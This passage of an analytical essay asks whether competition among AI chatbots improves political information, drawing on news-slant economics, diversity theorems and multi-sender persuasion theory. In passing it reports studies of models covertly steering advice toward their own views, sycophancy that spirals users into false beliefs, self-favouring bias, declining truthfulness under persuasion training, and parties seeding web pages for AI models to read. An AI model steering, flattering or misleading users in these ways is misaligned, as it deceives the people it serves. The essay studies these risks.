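When the profile stated no view, none of the models recommended the Communist Party more than about 7% of the time. When the voter opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution, that share rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Left-leaning views on defence spending and nuclear power had similar effects. The Social Democratic Party and Reiwa, another left-wing party, held equally left-leaning positions on the constitution and nuclear power, so they matched these voters too. Wanting to remove the consumption tax on food or admit more foreign workers, however, hardly changed how often the models recommended the Communists.

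Miyazaki and Hall attribute the convergence to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Akahata*, free on an open website, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The party's site was among the sources the models cited most. When the researchers asked models to classify web pages, the models often labelled *Akahata* as news media instead of party publicity.

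This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from citations and did not test it by blocking the models from the site or giving them access to the newspapers. Some of their results fit it badly. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet they showed the strongest pull towards the Communists on the constitution. When the researchers repeated the test with newer models after the election, left-leaning views raised GPT-5.4's Communist recommendations by 56 points with web search and 60 points without it. Search also made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.6. However, two of the older models became much less likely to recommend the Communists when they could not search. The open website may have influenced some models through their training data rather than through search, or the models may associate pacifism with the Communists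 more than with smaller parties.

Whatever the cause, a left-leaning voter who checked one model's advice against the other four would often have found the same recommendation. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall predicts that parties elsewhere will exploit this by writing web pages for AI models to read, much as the owner of the Ballot Brief did in the United States. Each successful attempt would give several models the same slant at once.

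### Models that learn from each other's text

Models also influence each other over time, because one model's text can end up in the next model's training data. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, it loses rare information and accumulates mistakes. Researchers call this model collapse. The social counterpart is knowledge collapse, in which the ideas people hold narrow to a small and possibly inaccurate set.

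Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several models slows the process. They split a fixed amount of Wikipedia text at random into equal parts, one for each model. Separate runs used 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, all starting as identical copies of a small language model. After training on its part, each model wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the models to train them again. They repeated the cycle for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that they had not trained on.

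A single model with all the data did best over the first two or three rounds but then quickly got worse. The sixteen models started badly, because each had seen only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. The best number of models rose when Hodel and West ran more rounds, and it reached sixteen with a larger model. Mixing in 10% fresh human text at each round narrowed the gap between one model and many but left the pattern much the same.

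Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from its own output but can still learn something new from the output of a model trained on different material. This benefit depends on differences in training data, so companies that all train on the same web would get much less of it, even if they gave their models opposite politics.

Applying this result to today's chatbots is speculative, because the models in the experiment were thousands of times smaller and predicting Wikipedia's wording is only loosely related to getting facts right. But Hodel and West measured the quality of the individual models, not of a pooled answer. If the same thing happens at full scale, variety would help even people who use only one model.

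### Do diverse teams beat the best individuals?

Voting and averaging combine finished answers, but models could also work on a problem together, each improving on another's work. The best-known argument that diversity helps here is a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page.

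Hong and Page imagine a problem with many possible solutions, each with a score. Every problem solver has a method for moving from one solution to a better one, and eventually gets stuck at a solution that the method can't improve. A group works like a relay. The first member goes as far as possible, the next continues from there, and the group stops only when nobody can improve the result. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

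- No single solver always finds the best solution.
- For any solution except the best one, somebody in the population can improve it.
- The population is very large, and so is the group drawn from it.

A randomly chosen group will then almost certainly outperform a group of the same size consisting of the best individuals. In a large enough population, the top performers all use nearly the same method, so they get stuck in the same places. Wherever they get stuck, a large random group will almost certainly include someone who can make progress.

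In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the result. She showed that the theorem was false without an extra condition, and argued that the corrected version was trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that the random group contains someone who can solve each difficulty, and that the "best" group is in effect one person copied many times, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. She also argued that the random groups in Hong and Page's supporting computer simulations did well because of their randomness rather than their diversity.

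The philosopher Daniel Singer answered the point about randomness in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that diversity does explain the groups' success. But *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), which he wrote with Patrick Grim and others, found that the result depends on the kind of problem. In the original simulations the scores were random, so a good solution gave no clue to where a better one might be. When neighbouring solutions had similar scores, as they do in many real problems, groups of the best individuals could do better than diverse groups. Thompson's criticism therefore succeeds against anyone who cites the theorem as proof that diverse groups are generally better. The narrower point that a team gains little from members who all get stuck in the same place is still sensible.

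Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) extend the idea to AI in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They argue that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse communities of AI models than from one superintelligent model. They expect such communities to search more widely, pursue unpopular hypotheses for longer, and let some models take risks while others check the evidence. Their example of an unpopular hypothesis is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out. The theory survived only because a few researchers kept working on it until they proved it right. Models could disagree in this way without the personal friction that makes diverse human teams hard to run.

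Singer and Garzino Demo say the models have to differ in useful ways and work together. Asking one model to criticise its own answer is not enough, because the critic has the same gaps in its training. They are most hopeful about models with different training data and internal designs, whose errors they expect to be much less correlated. The measurements by Kim and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since accurate models shared errors across companies and designs. However, few developers have yet tried to make models as different as Singer and Garzino Demo propose.

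Hong and Page's argument is about research teams and applies poorly to a public that chooses among politically different chatbots. In their relay, everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better. A left-wing and a right-wing model may rank the solutions differently, so one would undo what counts as progress for the other. Competing chatbots also don't normally build on each other's answers. The argument does apply if a journalist or fact-checker uses several models to investigate a factual question, because the models then have a common goal and a person decides which contribution is an improvement.

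### One person with five models, or five people with one each

Only people who combine the models' answers gain from voting or averaging. In the earlier example of five independent models that are each right 70% of the time, a person who asks all five and follows the majority will be right 84% of the time. But if five equal groups of people each use one of the models, every person is still right only 70% of the time. On average, 30% of the population will be wrong on a question, the same as if everybody used a single model.

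Using five models instead of one changes how the mistakes are distributed. With a single model, everybody is wrong on 30% of questions and nobody is wrong on the rest. With five, people almost never all get the same question wrong. If the question goes to a referendum and people vote for their model's answer, the majority will be right 84% of the time instead of 70%.

Variety can also make errors easier to notice. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of the five models would disagree 83% of the time, so people who talked to users of other models would often have a reason to check the answers they got. Correlated errors reduce both benefits, because models that make the same mistake don't outvote or contradict each other.

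The referendum result also requires that no model has too many users. If one of the five serves 60% of the population, the majority always follows it and is right only 70% of the time. The person who asks all five models and counts each equally avoids this problem but has to do five times the work.

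## Whether competition makes news more accurate

The argument for variety also depends on its third premise, that competition discourages falsehood because users leave a source when rivals expose its false claims. Economists who have studied news outlets find that competition usually reduces slant that owners want but can increase slant that readers want.

### Slant that owners want

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, show that if readers want only accurate information, even a monopoly newspaper would report exactly what it knows, because slant would reduce what readers were willing to pay. A second newspaper would lower the price without changing the reporting. So competition can improve accuracy only where something else makes the news inaccurate.

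An owner's politics can make news less accurate. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a survey of the theory, describes an owner who earns advertising revenue from every reader and gains when readers act as the owner wishes, for instance by voting for a certain party. An owner who has no rival and cares enough about politics will slant the news, but never completely, because nobody would spend time on a report that carried no information.

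With two outlets, every reader chooses the less slanted one. Each outlet can therefore win the whole audience by slanting slightly less than the other, so both keep reducing their slant until neither has any. This result holds even if both owners support the same party, but it requires readers who can see how slanted each outlet is and who object to it. In a related model by Isabelle Brocas and colleagues, which the survey describes, outlets can obscure each other's reporting. Two outlets are then not enough to remove slant, but two on each political side are.

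### Readers who want agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer's main model has readers who like news that fits their beliefs, though they also dislike heavy slant. A reader's satisfaction with a newspaper is:

a constant − c × (slant)² − k × (report − belief)² − price

A newspaper receives some data and reports the data plus a slant. Let k be how much readers care about agreement with their beliefs, and c how much they care about accuracy. If all readers share one belief, the most profitable report is a weighted average of the data and that belief, with a weight of k/(c + k) on the belief. Two competing newspapers both print this report and drive the price down to zero. Competition therefore does not make news more accurate on subjects where nearly everyone has the same prejudice, such as a widely disliked foreign country.

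When readers disagree, competition changes what newspapers print. Suppose readers' beliefs about the economy are spread evenly from −1 (gloomy) to 1 (cheerful), and that c and k both equal 1. Each newspaper chooses a position to slant towards, and its report falls halfway between that position and the data. A monopolist that wants every reader chooses 0. Two rivals first choose positions and then set prices. If their positions are close, readers see the two papers as almost the same product, so neither can charge much. The table applies Mullainathan and Shleifer's formulas to a market of 100 readers.

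| Gloomy paper's position | Cheerful paper's position | Gloomy paper's price | Gloomy paper's readers | Gloomy paper's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.00 | 50 | 100 |
| −1.5 | 1 | 2.29 | 46 | 105 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 2.71 | 54 | 147 |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 50 | 150 |
| −2 | 1.5 | 3.21 | 46 | 147 |

When the cheerful paper is at 1, the gloomy paper earns more by moving from −1 to −1.5. It loses four readers, but it makes up more than that loss by charging a higher price. Once the papers are at −1.5 and 1.5, neither can earn more by moving, and both are more extreme than their most extreme readers. If the data are then 0.4, the gloomy paper prints −0.55 and the cheerful one prints 0.95, whereas a monopolist would have printed 0.2.

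Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant the news by leaving facts out rather than inventing them, so people who read both papers are much better informed. In their illustration, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One paper announces growing fears of recession, gives the new rate and quotes a critic of the government, but doesn't mention the old rate. The other announces a turnaround and reports that unemployment inched up by 0.2 points, but omits the rate itself. Neither prints anything false, and someone who reads both learns all the facts that the two papers had.

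This "conscientious reader" is better informed by two newspapers with opposite slants than by one moderate newspaper or by two with the same slant, which leave out the same facts. The reader still misses any facts that both papers omit. Mullainathan and Shleifer's results thus support both sides of the argument about variety. Competition makes the typical reader's news less accurate but gives Mill's bystander a fuller picture, and which effect matters more depends on how many people read both papers.

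### Outlets that want to look reliable

Gentzkow and Shapiro argue in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that outlets may tell readers what they expect to hear even when readers want only the truth. The survey by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone gives a simplified version of the argument, in which some outlets always know the truth and ordinary outlets have evidence that is only sometimes right. Readers can't tell which kind they are reading, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports seem plausible.

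Suppose readers think there is an 80% chance that a tax cut helped the economy, and an ordinary outlet's evidence is right 70% of the time. Readers expect an outlet that always knows the truth to report that the tax cut helped 80% of the time, but an honest ordinary outlet to report this only 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A report that the tax cut failed therefore makes readers suspect that the outlet is ordinary. To look like the outlet that always knows the truth, the ordinary outlet has to report that the tax cut helped 80% of the time. Out of 100 cases, its evidence indicates that the tax cut failed in 38, and it reports the opposite in 18 of those, or 47%.

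In general, if readers give their favoured answer a probability p and an ordinary outlet's evidence is right with probability q, the share of unwelcome findings that it misreports is:

(2p − 1)(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

If the evidence were right 90% of the time, the outlet would misreport 23% of its unwelcome findings. Outlets slant less when they are better informed and more when their readers are more certain. Slanting can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets, whose readers value the news less. An outlet cannot solve this by promising to be honest, because readers cannot check the promise.

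Outlets are less tempted to slant the news if readers are likely to learn the truth later, and not tempted at all if readers are sure to. The theory therefore predicts little slant about weather or election results and more slant about the effects of a tax cut. In this case, competition makes news more accurate because readers can check one outlet's report against another's, and it works most reliably on questions that events eventually settle.

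### Rational readers who learn about different things

More competition can also divide people who read only accurate news. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) models a proposed policy with some effects that everybody values the same way and others that people value differently. For example, a healthcare bill might improve the quality of care, which everybody wants, and also increase the deficit and redistribute income, which people value differently. Outlets have limited reporters and pages, so covering one effect more means covering another less. Each voter chooses one outlet and then approves or rejects the policy, which is more likely to pass if more voters approve.

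A single outlet makes the most money by covering only the quality of care, because that interests every reader. As outlets multiply, each serves a narrower group and gives more space to that group's own concerns. With unlimited outlets, each reader gets coverage split equally between the quality of care and whatever that reader cares about most. The model's formulas imply that the average correlation between two voters' opinions of the bill falls from 0.5 with one outlet to 0.25 with unlimited outlets.

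Each voter now pays less for news and learns more about what matters to them personally. But the outcome depends mostly on other people's votes, which now reflect the shared concern less. Perego and Yuksel prove that this loss outweighs the gain in any society of at least 22 people. Even a bill that every fully informed voter would support becomes less likely to pass. Nobody in this model believes anything false, so competition damages agreement about policy and the common factual basis for argument rather than the accuracy of each person's beliefs.

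Perego and Yuksel acknowledge that competition improves outcomes in most earlier models with rational readers. Their result depends on limits on how much people can learn. It still holds if readers divide a fixed amount of time among several outlets, at least in a comparison of a monopoly with perfect competition.

In *Manufactured Ignorance*, Jann and Schottmüller (2025) reach an even more pessimistic result with readers who have no prior biases. These readers value news partly because it tells them what their neighbours think. Outlets make their reporting less informative so that readers see them as less interchangeable and will pay more. Jann and Schottmüller suggest that better news may require limits on how far outlets differentiate themselves, such as fairness rules.

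### What happened in newspaper markets

American newspapers have mostly followed their readers' politics. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) compared the news pages of 433 daily papers with speeches in Congress in 2005, and counted a paper as slanted to the right if its language resembled the Republicans'. For example, Republicans in Congress called the tax on inherited wealth the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats called it the "death tax" 35 times and the "estate tax" 195 times.

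Readers' politics explained 22% of the differences in slant between newspapers in the same state. Owners explained 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average newspaper was close to its most profitable slant, and moving one standard deviation away would have cost it about 18% of its variable profit, though this estimate is imprecise. Newspapers might have shaped their readers' politics instead of following them, so Gentzkow and Shapiro also predicted each area's politics from how many people went to church, which a newspaper is unlikely to change. The relationship between readers' politics and slant was about as strong when they used these predictions.

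These results support theories that attribute slant to readers' preferences. However, they don't test the effect of competition, because nearly all the newspapers were local monopolies. They also can't show which newspapers were accurate, because slant was measured against politicians' language. Owners also had more influence when their own money was at stake. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study which found that newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably if their parent companies stood to gain from it.

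*Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) studies American newspapers in 1924, when many small cities had several dailies and most papers had declared a party. Of the 338 cities in the data with more than one daily, 54% had at least one Republican and one Democratic paper. A new paper was 23 percentage points more likely to be Republican if the Republican vote in its area was 10 points higher, but 15 points less likely if the city already had one more Republican paper. The publisher E. W. Scripps likewise had the papers in his chain promote Republican ideas where the established paper was Democratic, and vice versa.

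The researchers estimated that if new papers had ignored their rivals, the number of cities with papers from both parties would have fallen by almost half. Competition did produce variety, as Mullainathan and Shleifer predict. But the data classify each paper only as Republican or Democratic, so they can't confirm their other prediction, that rivals become more extreme than their readers.

It is less clear whether additional newspapers improved public knowledge. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) used the timing of openings and closures of American dailies between 1869 and 2004. An additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, but a town's second or third paper added much less than its first. By contrast, *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) found that new papers in Italian cities raised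 turnout and made local government more efficient, even where a city already had a paper. Turnout and efficient government are only indirect signs that people know more.

A new competitor can also leave each newspaper with less money for reporting. If two papers share the readers and advertisers that used to support one, each may have to employ fewer journalists. Julia Cagé studied this in French local newspapers in *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation* (2014; final version 2020). According to Perego and Yuksel, she found that more competition was associated with lower-quality information. Counting sources can therefore mislead, because two thinly staffed newsrooms may together uncover less than one well-staffed newsroom.

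### How the market for AI models differs

AI models resemble newspapers in that people can choose among them and companies can slant them. But a user gets political answers from the same product that writes code and summarises contracts, which changes several of the predictions.

People and companies pay for AI models largely to do work, and for much of that work they find out fairly quickly whether the model was right, as when they run code it wrote. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's terms, these customers care a lot about accuracy and little about agreement. In the reputation model, they are very likely to learn the truth. Both theories therefore predict that AI models will be more accurate than newspapers, at least in skills that carry over to politics, such as reading a table or finding an official deadline. The pressure to be accurate is much weaker for questions such as whether immigration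 lowers wages, because few customers will ever find out if the model gets the answer wrong, and a company can change the answer without making the model worse at coding.

The same fact gives the owners of AI companies more freedom to slant their models. A newspaper that strayed from its readers' politics risked a large part of its profit, but an AI company whose customers mainly want working code would probably lose much less by giving them political answers they dislike. The finding that owners explain only 4% of newspaper slant therefore probably understates how much owners influence AI models.

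There is some evidence of such influence. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how much models favour the companies that made them, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is impartial. It estimated 0.15 for xAI. This is a modest tilt on a subject where the owner's interest is obvious, much like the newspapers' coverage of the Telecommunications Act.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested models on questions with no correct answer, including public policy and moral dilemmas. It first made each model pick a side, then examined whether the model's advice followed its own position or the user's. It found that models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions, some more than others. The developer controls the slant when advice follows the model's position, while advice that follows the user's position is closer to Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers. It matters that the steering is covert because,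 in the theory, competition removes owners' slant only if users can see it.

Companies that offer free chatbots have one less reason to make them politically extreme. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers take more extreme positions than their readers so that they can charge higher prices. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone describe a model by Jean Gabszewicz and colleagues in which selling advertising makes newspapers more similar and may lead them to charge nothing. Companies that charge for AI models can distinguish themselves by capability, speed or price instead of politics. Competing AI models are therefore more likely to be similar and fairly moderate.

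The cost of training a leading model also limits how many independent rivals there can be. In Perego and Yuksel's model, having fewer rivals leads to less specialisation and more agreement, but it leaves users with fewer separate sources to check. The study of newspapers in 1924 shows how costs can restrict variety. In its simulation, the share of households living in cities with papers from both parties rose from 28% to 41% when rival papers were allowed to set prices together, mainly because more papers could cover their costs.

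Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training a new model, so the market could still contain many political versions of a few base models. Some companies restrict political fine-tuning. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models trained to compete for audiences, found strict safeguards on election-related fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, but no comparable limits on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media. A developer who starts from a downloadable model doesn't have to use such a service.

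Cagé's problem may appear among the newspapers that AI models read. *Media Competition and News Diets*, by Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, analysed the arrival of television in the United States, using data on newspapers from 1944 to 1964. Local papers sold their own reporting in a bundle with national news, so a new source of national news could make the bundle less valuable and reduce the supply of local news. Chatbots that answer readers' questions could reduce original reporting by today's news sites in the same way. Every AI model would then have fewer original reports to draw on, however many models there were.

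Personalization is a bigger departure from the newspaper models, because a newspaper prints the same edition for everybody, while a chatbot can slant each answer towards the person asking. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that a monopolist with two newspapers would slant them towards different readers' tastes but would not go beyond the most extreme readers, because it has no rival to differentiate itself from. One company with a personalizing model is in a similar position. If so, its slant would be less extreme than that of competing newspapers, but every group would get a separate version of the news. The division Perego and Yuksel attribute to competition could also arise with a single AI model, if each user asks only about the effects of a bill that concern them personally.

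Personalization also weakens the main benefit that Mullainathan and Shleifer find in variety. Their conscientious reader gains because the two newspapers omit different facts. If two chatbots both adapt to the same conservative user, they may omit the same facts, and the user learns little by asking the second. A theorem about competing misaligned models likewise holds only if the models' aims differ in a way that balances out for the user. Users can recover some of the benefit by asking each chatbot for the case against their own view.

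Competition for users doesn't automatically reward the kind of variety that helps them. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on regulation, argues that competition can reduce bias when models are about equally accurate but lean in different directions. It adds that competition for market share is not enough, because companies profit from attention while users bear most of the harm of being misinformed. The paper reasons about incentives without a formal model, but it agrees with the news economics on the main point, that companies compete on whatever customers notice and reward.

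Some owners and governments may accept losses in order to influence what people believe. In the theory of owners' slant, this willingness makes an outlet without competitors more slanted, but an honest rival can still take its audience. Competition doesn't provide this protection if the slanted model is so cheap or so good at other tasks that people use it anyway. It also fails if a government imposes the same limits on every company, because then no rival is free to offer more accurate answers. Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that their finding about owners may not apply where the state owns more of the media or the press is less free. In China, for example, users who can choose only among approved chatbots gain little from competition when they ask about Tiananmen Square.

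## Whether rival models keep one another honest

Competition could also improve what users learn if each AI company wants to influence them in a different direction. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that several models with self-serving goals can together serve a user about as well as one model that shares the user's goals. The proof assumes that the companies' biases balance out and that users know how each model behaves. But in most experiments with audiences that could not check what they read, models became less truthful as they learned to win people over.

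### A voter and several providers

Suppose a voter is deciding whether to support a tax cut. The right choice depends on facts she doesn't know, such as how the tax cut would affect jobs. She can ask several AI models, whose providers know more than she does but have their own goals.

Collina and colleagues describe each goal with a utility function, which scores every combination of the user's action and the facts from 0 to 1. The voter's score is high if she supports a good tax cut or opposes a bad one. A provider's score might be higher whenever she supports the tax cut, good or bad. Providers care about what she does, whichever model she uses, so they compete to influence her rather than to win her subscription.

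First, every provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will respond at each point in any conversation. In practice, the rule is the trained model plus its safety filters and refusal policy. The user sees all the rules and decides how to question the models. She then questions them, draws her conclusions and acts.

This set-up extends Bayesian persuasion, in which someone with information commits in advance to a rule for revealing it, and the listener knows the rule. Such commitment is a reasonable assumption for AI, because training a model takes far longer than asking it a question. The results apply to a Nash equilibrium, where no provider could raise its own score by changing its rule while the others kept theirs.

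### When the providers' goals balance out

The central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's goal. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull. For two points it is the line between them, and for three it is a triangle. Treating each goal as a point, the assumption is that the user's goal lies in or near the convex hull of the providers' goals:

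|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε, for every action a and every state of the facts y

Here u is the user's utility and U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities. The weights w₁ to wₖ are zero or positive and add up to 1. The constant c allows for providers that score everything higher or lower, and ε is the largest gap that remains. No single provider's goal has to be close to the user's.

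Suppose one provider wants to maximize u + b, where b is a bonus it gets whenever the voter supports the tax cut, and another wants to maximize u − b. The average of the two is u, so the condition holds with ε = 0. The biases don't have to be equal in size, since three parts of u + b and one part of u − 3b also average to u.

Now suppose the providers want u + b and u + 2b. Any weighted average favours the tax cut by between b and 2b, so no mix removes the bias they share. If b is 0.2, the best choice of weights and constant still leaves a gap of 0.1. The first provider alone would leave the same gap, so adding the second does not help.

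Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model wants good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drug. If every treatment is a drug with a sponsor, an equal mix of the models' preferences favours them all equally, so the bias doesn't affect how they compare. But if one of the treatments is exercise, which has no sponsor, every mix is biased towards drugs over exercise.

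A market in which most models lean left could therefore meet the condition on tax policy if just one provider leaned right. It would fail the condition on any subject where all the providers want the same thing. For instance, AI companies might all gain if voters opposed strict regulation of AI.

The proof shows that if the user were badly served, some provider would gain by switching to an honest conversation rule. Suppose that rule would raise the voter's score by 0.1 but make her much less likely to support the tax cut. The provider wanting u + b would lose 0.15 of its bonus, so adopting the rule would leave it 0.05 worse off. The provider wanting u − b would be 0.25 better off, so it would adopt the rule and the voter would follow its advice. Serving her badly is therefore not an equilibrium. If the providers instead wanted u + b and u + 2b, the honest rule would leave them worse off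 by 0.05 and 0.20, and neither would adopt it.

### Three guarantees

The first result assumes that a user talks to all the models and draws exactly the right conclusions from what she hears, and that a single model sharing her goals could lead her to the best action. In every equilibrium, her expected score is then within 2ε of what that model would give her.

The second result allows for a less calculating user. She honestly reports how good each option seems to her, and she is more likely, but not certain, to choose options that seem better. Her chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its estimated value. If λ is 10 and two options seem worth 0.8 and 0.6, she picks the first 88% of the time. The result also assumes that her information and the models' information are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less useful.

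This guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. Its error terms shrink so slowly that, for a choice between two options, the formula gives no meaningful bound until the conversation has lasted more than ten quadrillion rounds. Real conversations might go much better than this worst case, but the proof doesn't show that they would.

In the third result, the user tests every model and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. She again gets within 2ε of what the ideal model would give her, and this time the proof needs no assumption about how much a model could teach her. This result is the most relevant to everyday use, because many people and employers settle on one model. Users also have less to do than under the usual argument for variety, because they compare the models thoroughly at the start instead of comparing answers to every question.

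### Why the rivals have to respond to each other

Consulting advisers with opposite biases is not enough if the advisers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example involving a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge wants correct verdicts. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer an acquittal, but each gains more when the verdict they want is also correct. The judge's utility is the sum of theirs, so their biases cancel exactly.

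Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only that most defendants are guilty will convict. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. Exactly half of the defendants called innocent are guilty, and the judge acquits them all. The judge convicts only the other half of the guilty, so a third of the verdicts are wrong. Convicting everybody without hearing either lawyer would produce the same error rate.

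If the lawyers do respond to each other, the judge reaches the right verdict in every equilibrium. So the benefit depends on AI companies adjusting what their models reveal in response to what rival models reveal. A company that ignored its rivals' answers when choosing its own model's political answers would be like the oblivious prosecutor.

### Tests with ethical judgements, films and opinion polls

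Collina and colleagues tested whether models' goals might balance out in practice by looking for weighted mixes of models that matched a target better than any single model did. The first target was GPT-4.1 mini's judgments of 1,000 ethical scenarios when instructed to answer as an ordinary person relying on intuition. The mixes combined 100 versions of the same model, each given a different rewording of that instruction. The best mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. The second target was people's average ratings of films, and the reduction was about 71%. A plain average of all 100 versions did worse on films than the best single version, so the choice of weights matters.

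The researchers repeated both tests with more varied characters, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and an action-film fan, and got similar results. They also compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to Pew polls on subjects such as gender, race and climate. The best mix of models again matched people's answers better than the best single model.

These tests make the condition more plausible but don't show that it holds for the companies that sell AI models. They measure opinions and ratings, whereas the condition concerns what companies want users to do. They also report average error, while the theorem requires the gap to be small for every action and every state of the facts. Rewordings of one instruction are an especially easy case because they all have the same target.

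The same objection applies to the idea that imperfect attempts to build a well-meaning model will average out. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many models are enough if each one's errors are independent and centred on the user's goal. With ten actions and ten possible states, it takes 415 models to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1, and there are far fewer leading developers. If flaws in models' goals are as correlated as their factual errors, even 415 models might not be enough.

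The final test simulated the competition itself, using tables of utilities instead of language models. Each of up to six providers began with the rule that suited it best, and the user chose the rule that was best for her. The other providers then took turns offering a rule that both they and the user preferred to the current one, until none could. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guaranteed, and usually better. Adding a second provider often made a large difference. This confirms that the process can reach good outcomes when the user knows exactly what each rule is worth to her.

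### Users who know how each model behaves

The theorem assumes that the user sees every conversation rule. In practice, companies hide some of the instructions they give their models and change the models often. People can learn from experience how a model tends to answer, but they may misjudge it badly.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) examines a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly believes that the chatbot is always impartial, when it sometimes chooses its reply to please her. Suppose she starts out undecided about a claim and thinks that each supportive reply is one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. After ten such replies she will be 98% sure of the claim, even if the chatbot was only agreeing with her and its replies were no evidence for it.

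Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), studied advisers who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. They found that competition between advisers may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows what the advisers want. For example, a buyer who assumes the worst about whatever a seller leaves out forces even a single seller to disclose. If the listener is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition is generally not enough. AI models are a harder case because they can also state falsehoods, though links to sources let users check some claims.

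### Rivals with different evidence

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition between persuaders can increase or reduce the information they reveal. It identifies a condition under which competing persuaders never reveal less than they would if they colluded. Roughly, any one persuader must be able to reveal any additional information that the group as a whole could reveal. Legal and political thinkers have long held that competition between persuaders informs the public, and Gentzkow and Kamenica's slides for the paper give limits on media ownership, the First Amendment and courts with opposing lawyers as examples.

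*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) finds that more competition among persuaders tends to reveal more information when they can choose any kind of evidence, including evidence that overlaps with their rivals'. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) similarly finds that sellers who compete to be chosen by disclosing the quality of what they offer each disclose more as their number grows, and disclose everything in the limit. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye) reports a laboratory experiment in which two competing persuaders who spoke in turn revealed more in total than one persuader did.

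Most of this theory assumes that all the persuaders know the same facts, as *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) points out. AI models often have different information, since they draw on different web pages and some newspapers block them. If only one provider has an inconvenient fact and wants to hide it, its rivals cannot expose it. Competition is therefore most likely to correct a model's claims about public records that are available to every model.

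### Users who can measure accuracy, and want it

The third guarantee depends on users working out which model leads them to the best decisions, and this is much easier for code than for the effects of a tax cut. Independent testers can help, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue did by checking answers about how to vote, but they too need questions with known answers.

Checking only some answers can create new incentives to mislead. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) consider a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is on their subject. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company does best by moving some answers towards what users already believe. If users check all answers equally often, it does best by exaggerating, presumably because a well-informed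 source would often surprise them. No pattern of checking makes telling the truth the company's best policy. This is bleaker than the theory of newspaper reputation, in which newspapers had no incentive to slant when readers were sure to learn the truth.

Comparing two answers side by side may work better. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) considers an evaluator who has some knowledge and wants to choose the better-informed of two AI systems. If both answers fit what she knows, she picks the more extreme one, because a system that was guessing could have given a more moderate answer. The informed system then does best by telling the truth. Developers already train models on such comparisons, so this approach could make models more honest, provided that the people comparing answers look for knowledge rather than agreement with their own views.

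Many users may want something other than accuracy from a model. After short conversations with three AI systems, 54.6% of the 500 participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt understood. This preference may be limited, because *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no demand for more sycophancy than its baseline model already showed. The theorem assumes that a user's score depends only on her action and the facts, so she gains nothing from agreement. If real users do value agreement, a provider that switches to a more honest rule may lose them, and the proof fails.

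### Many users with different goals

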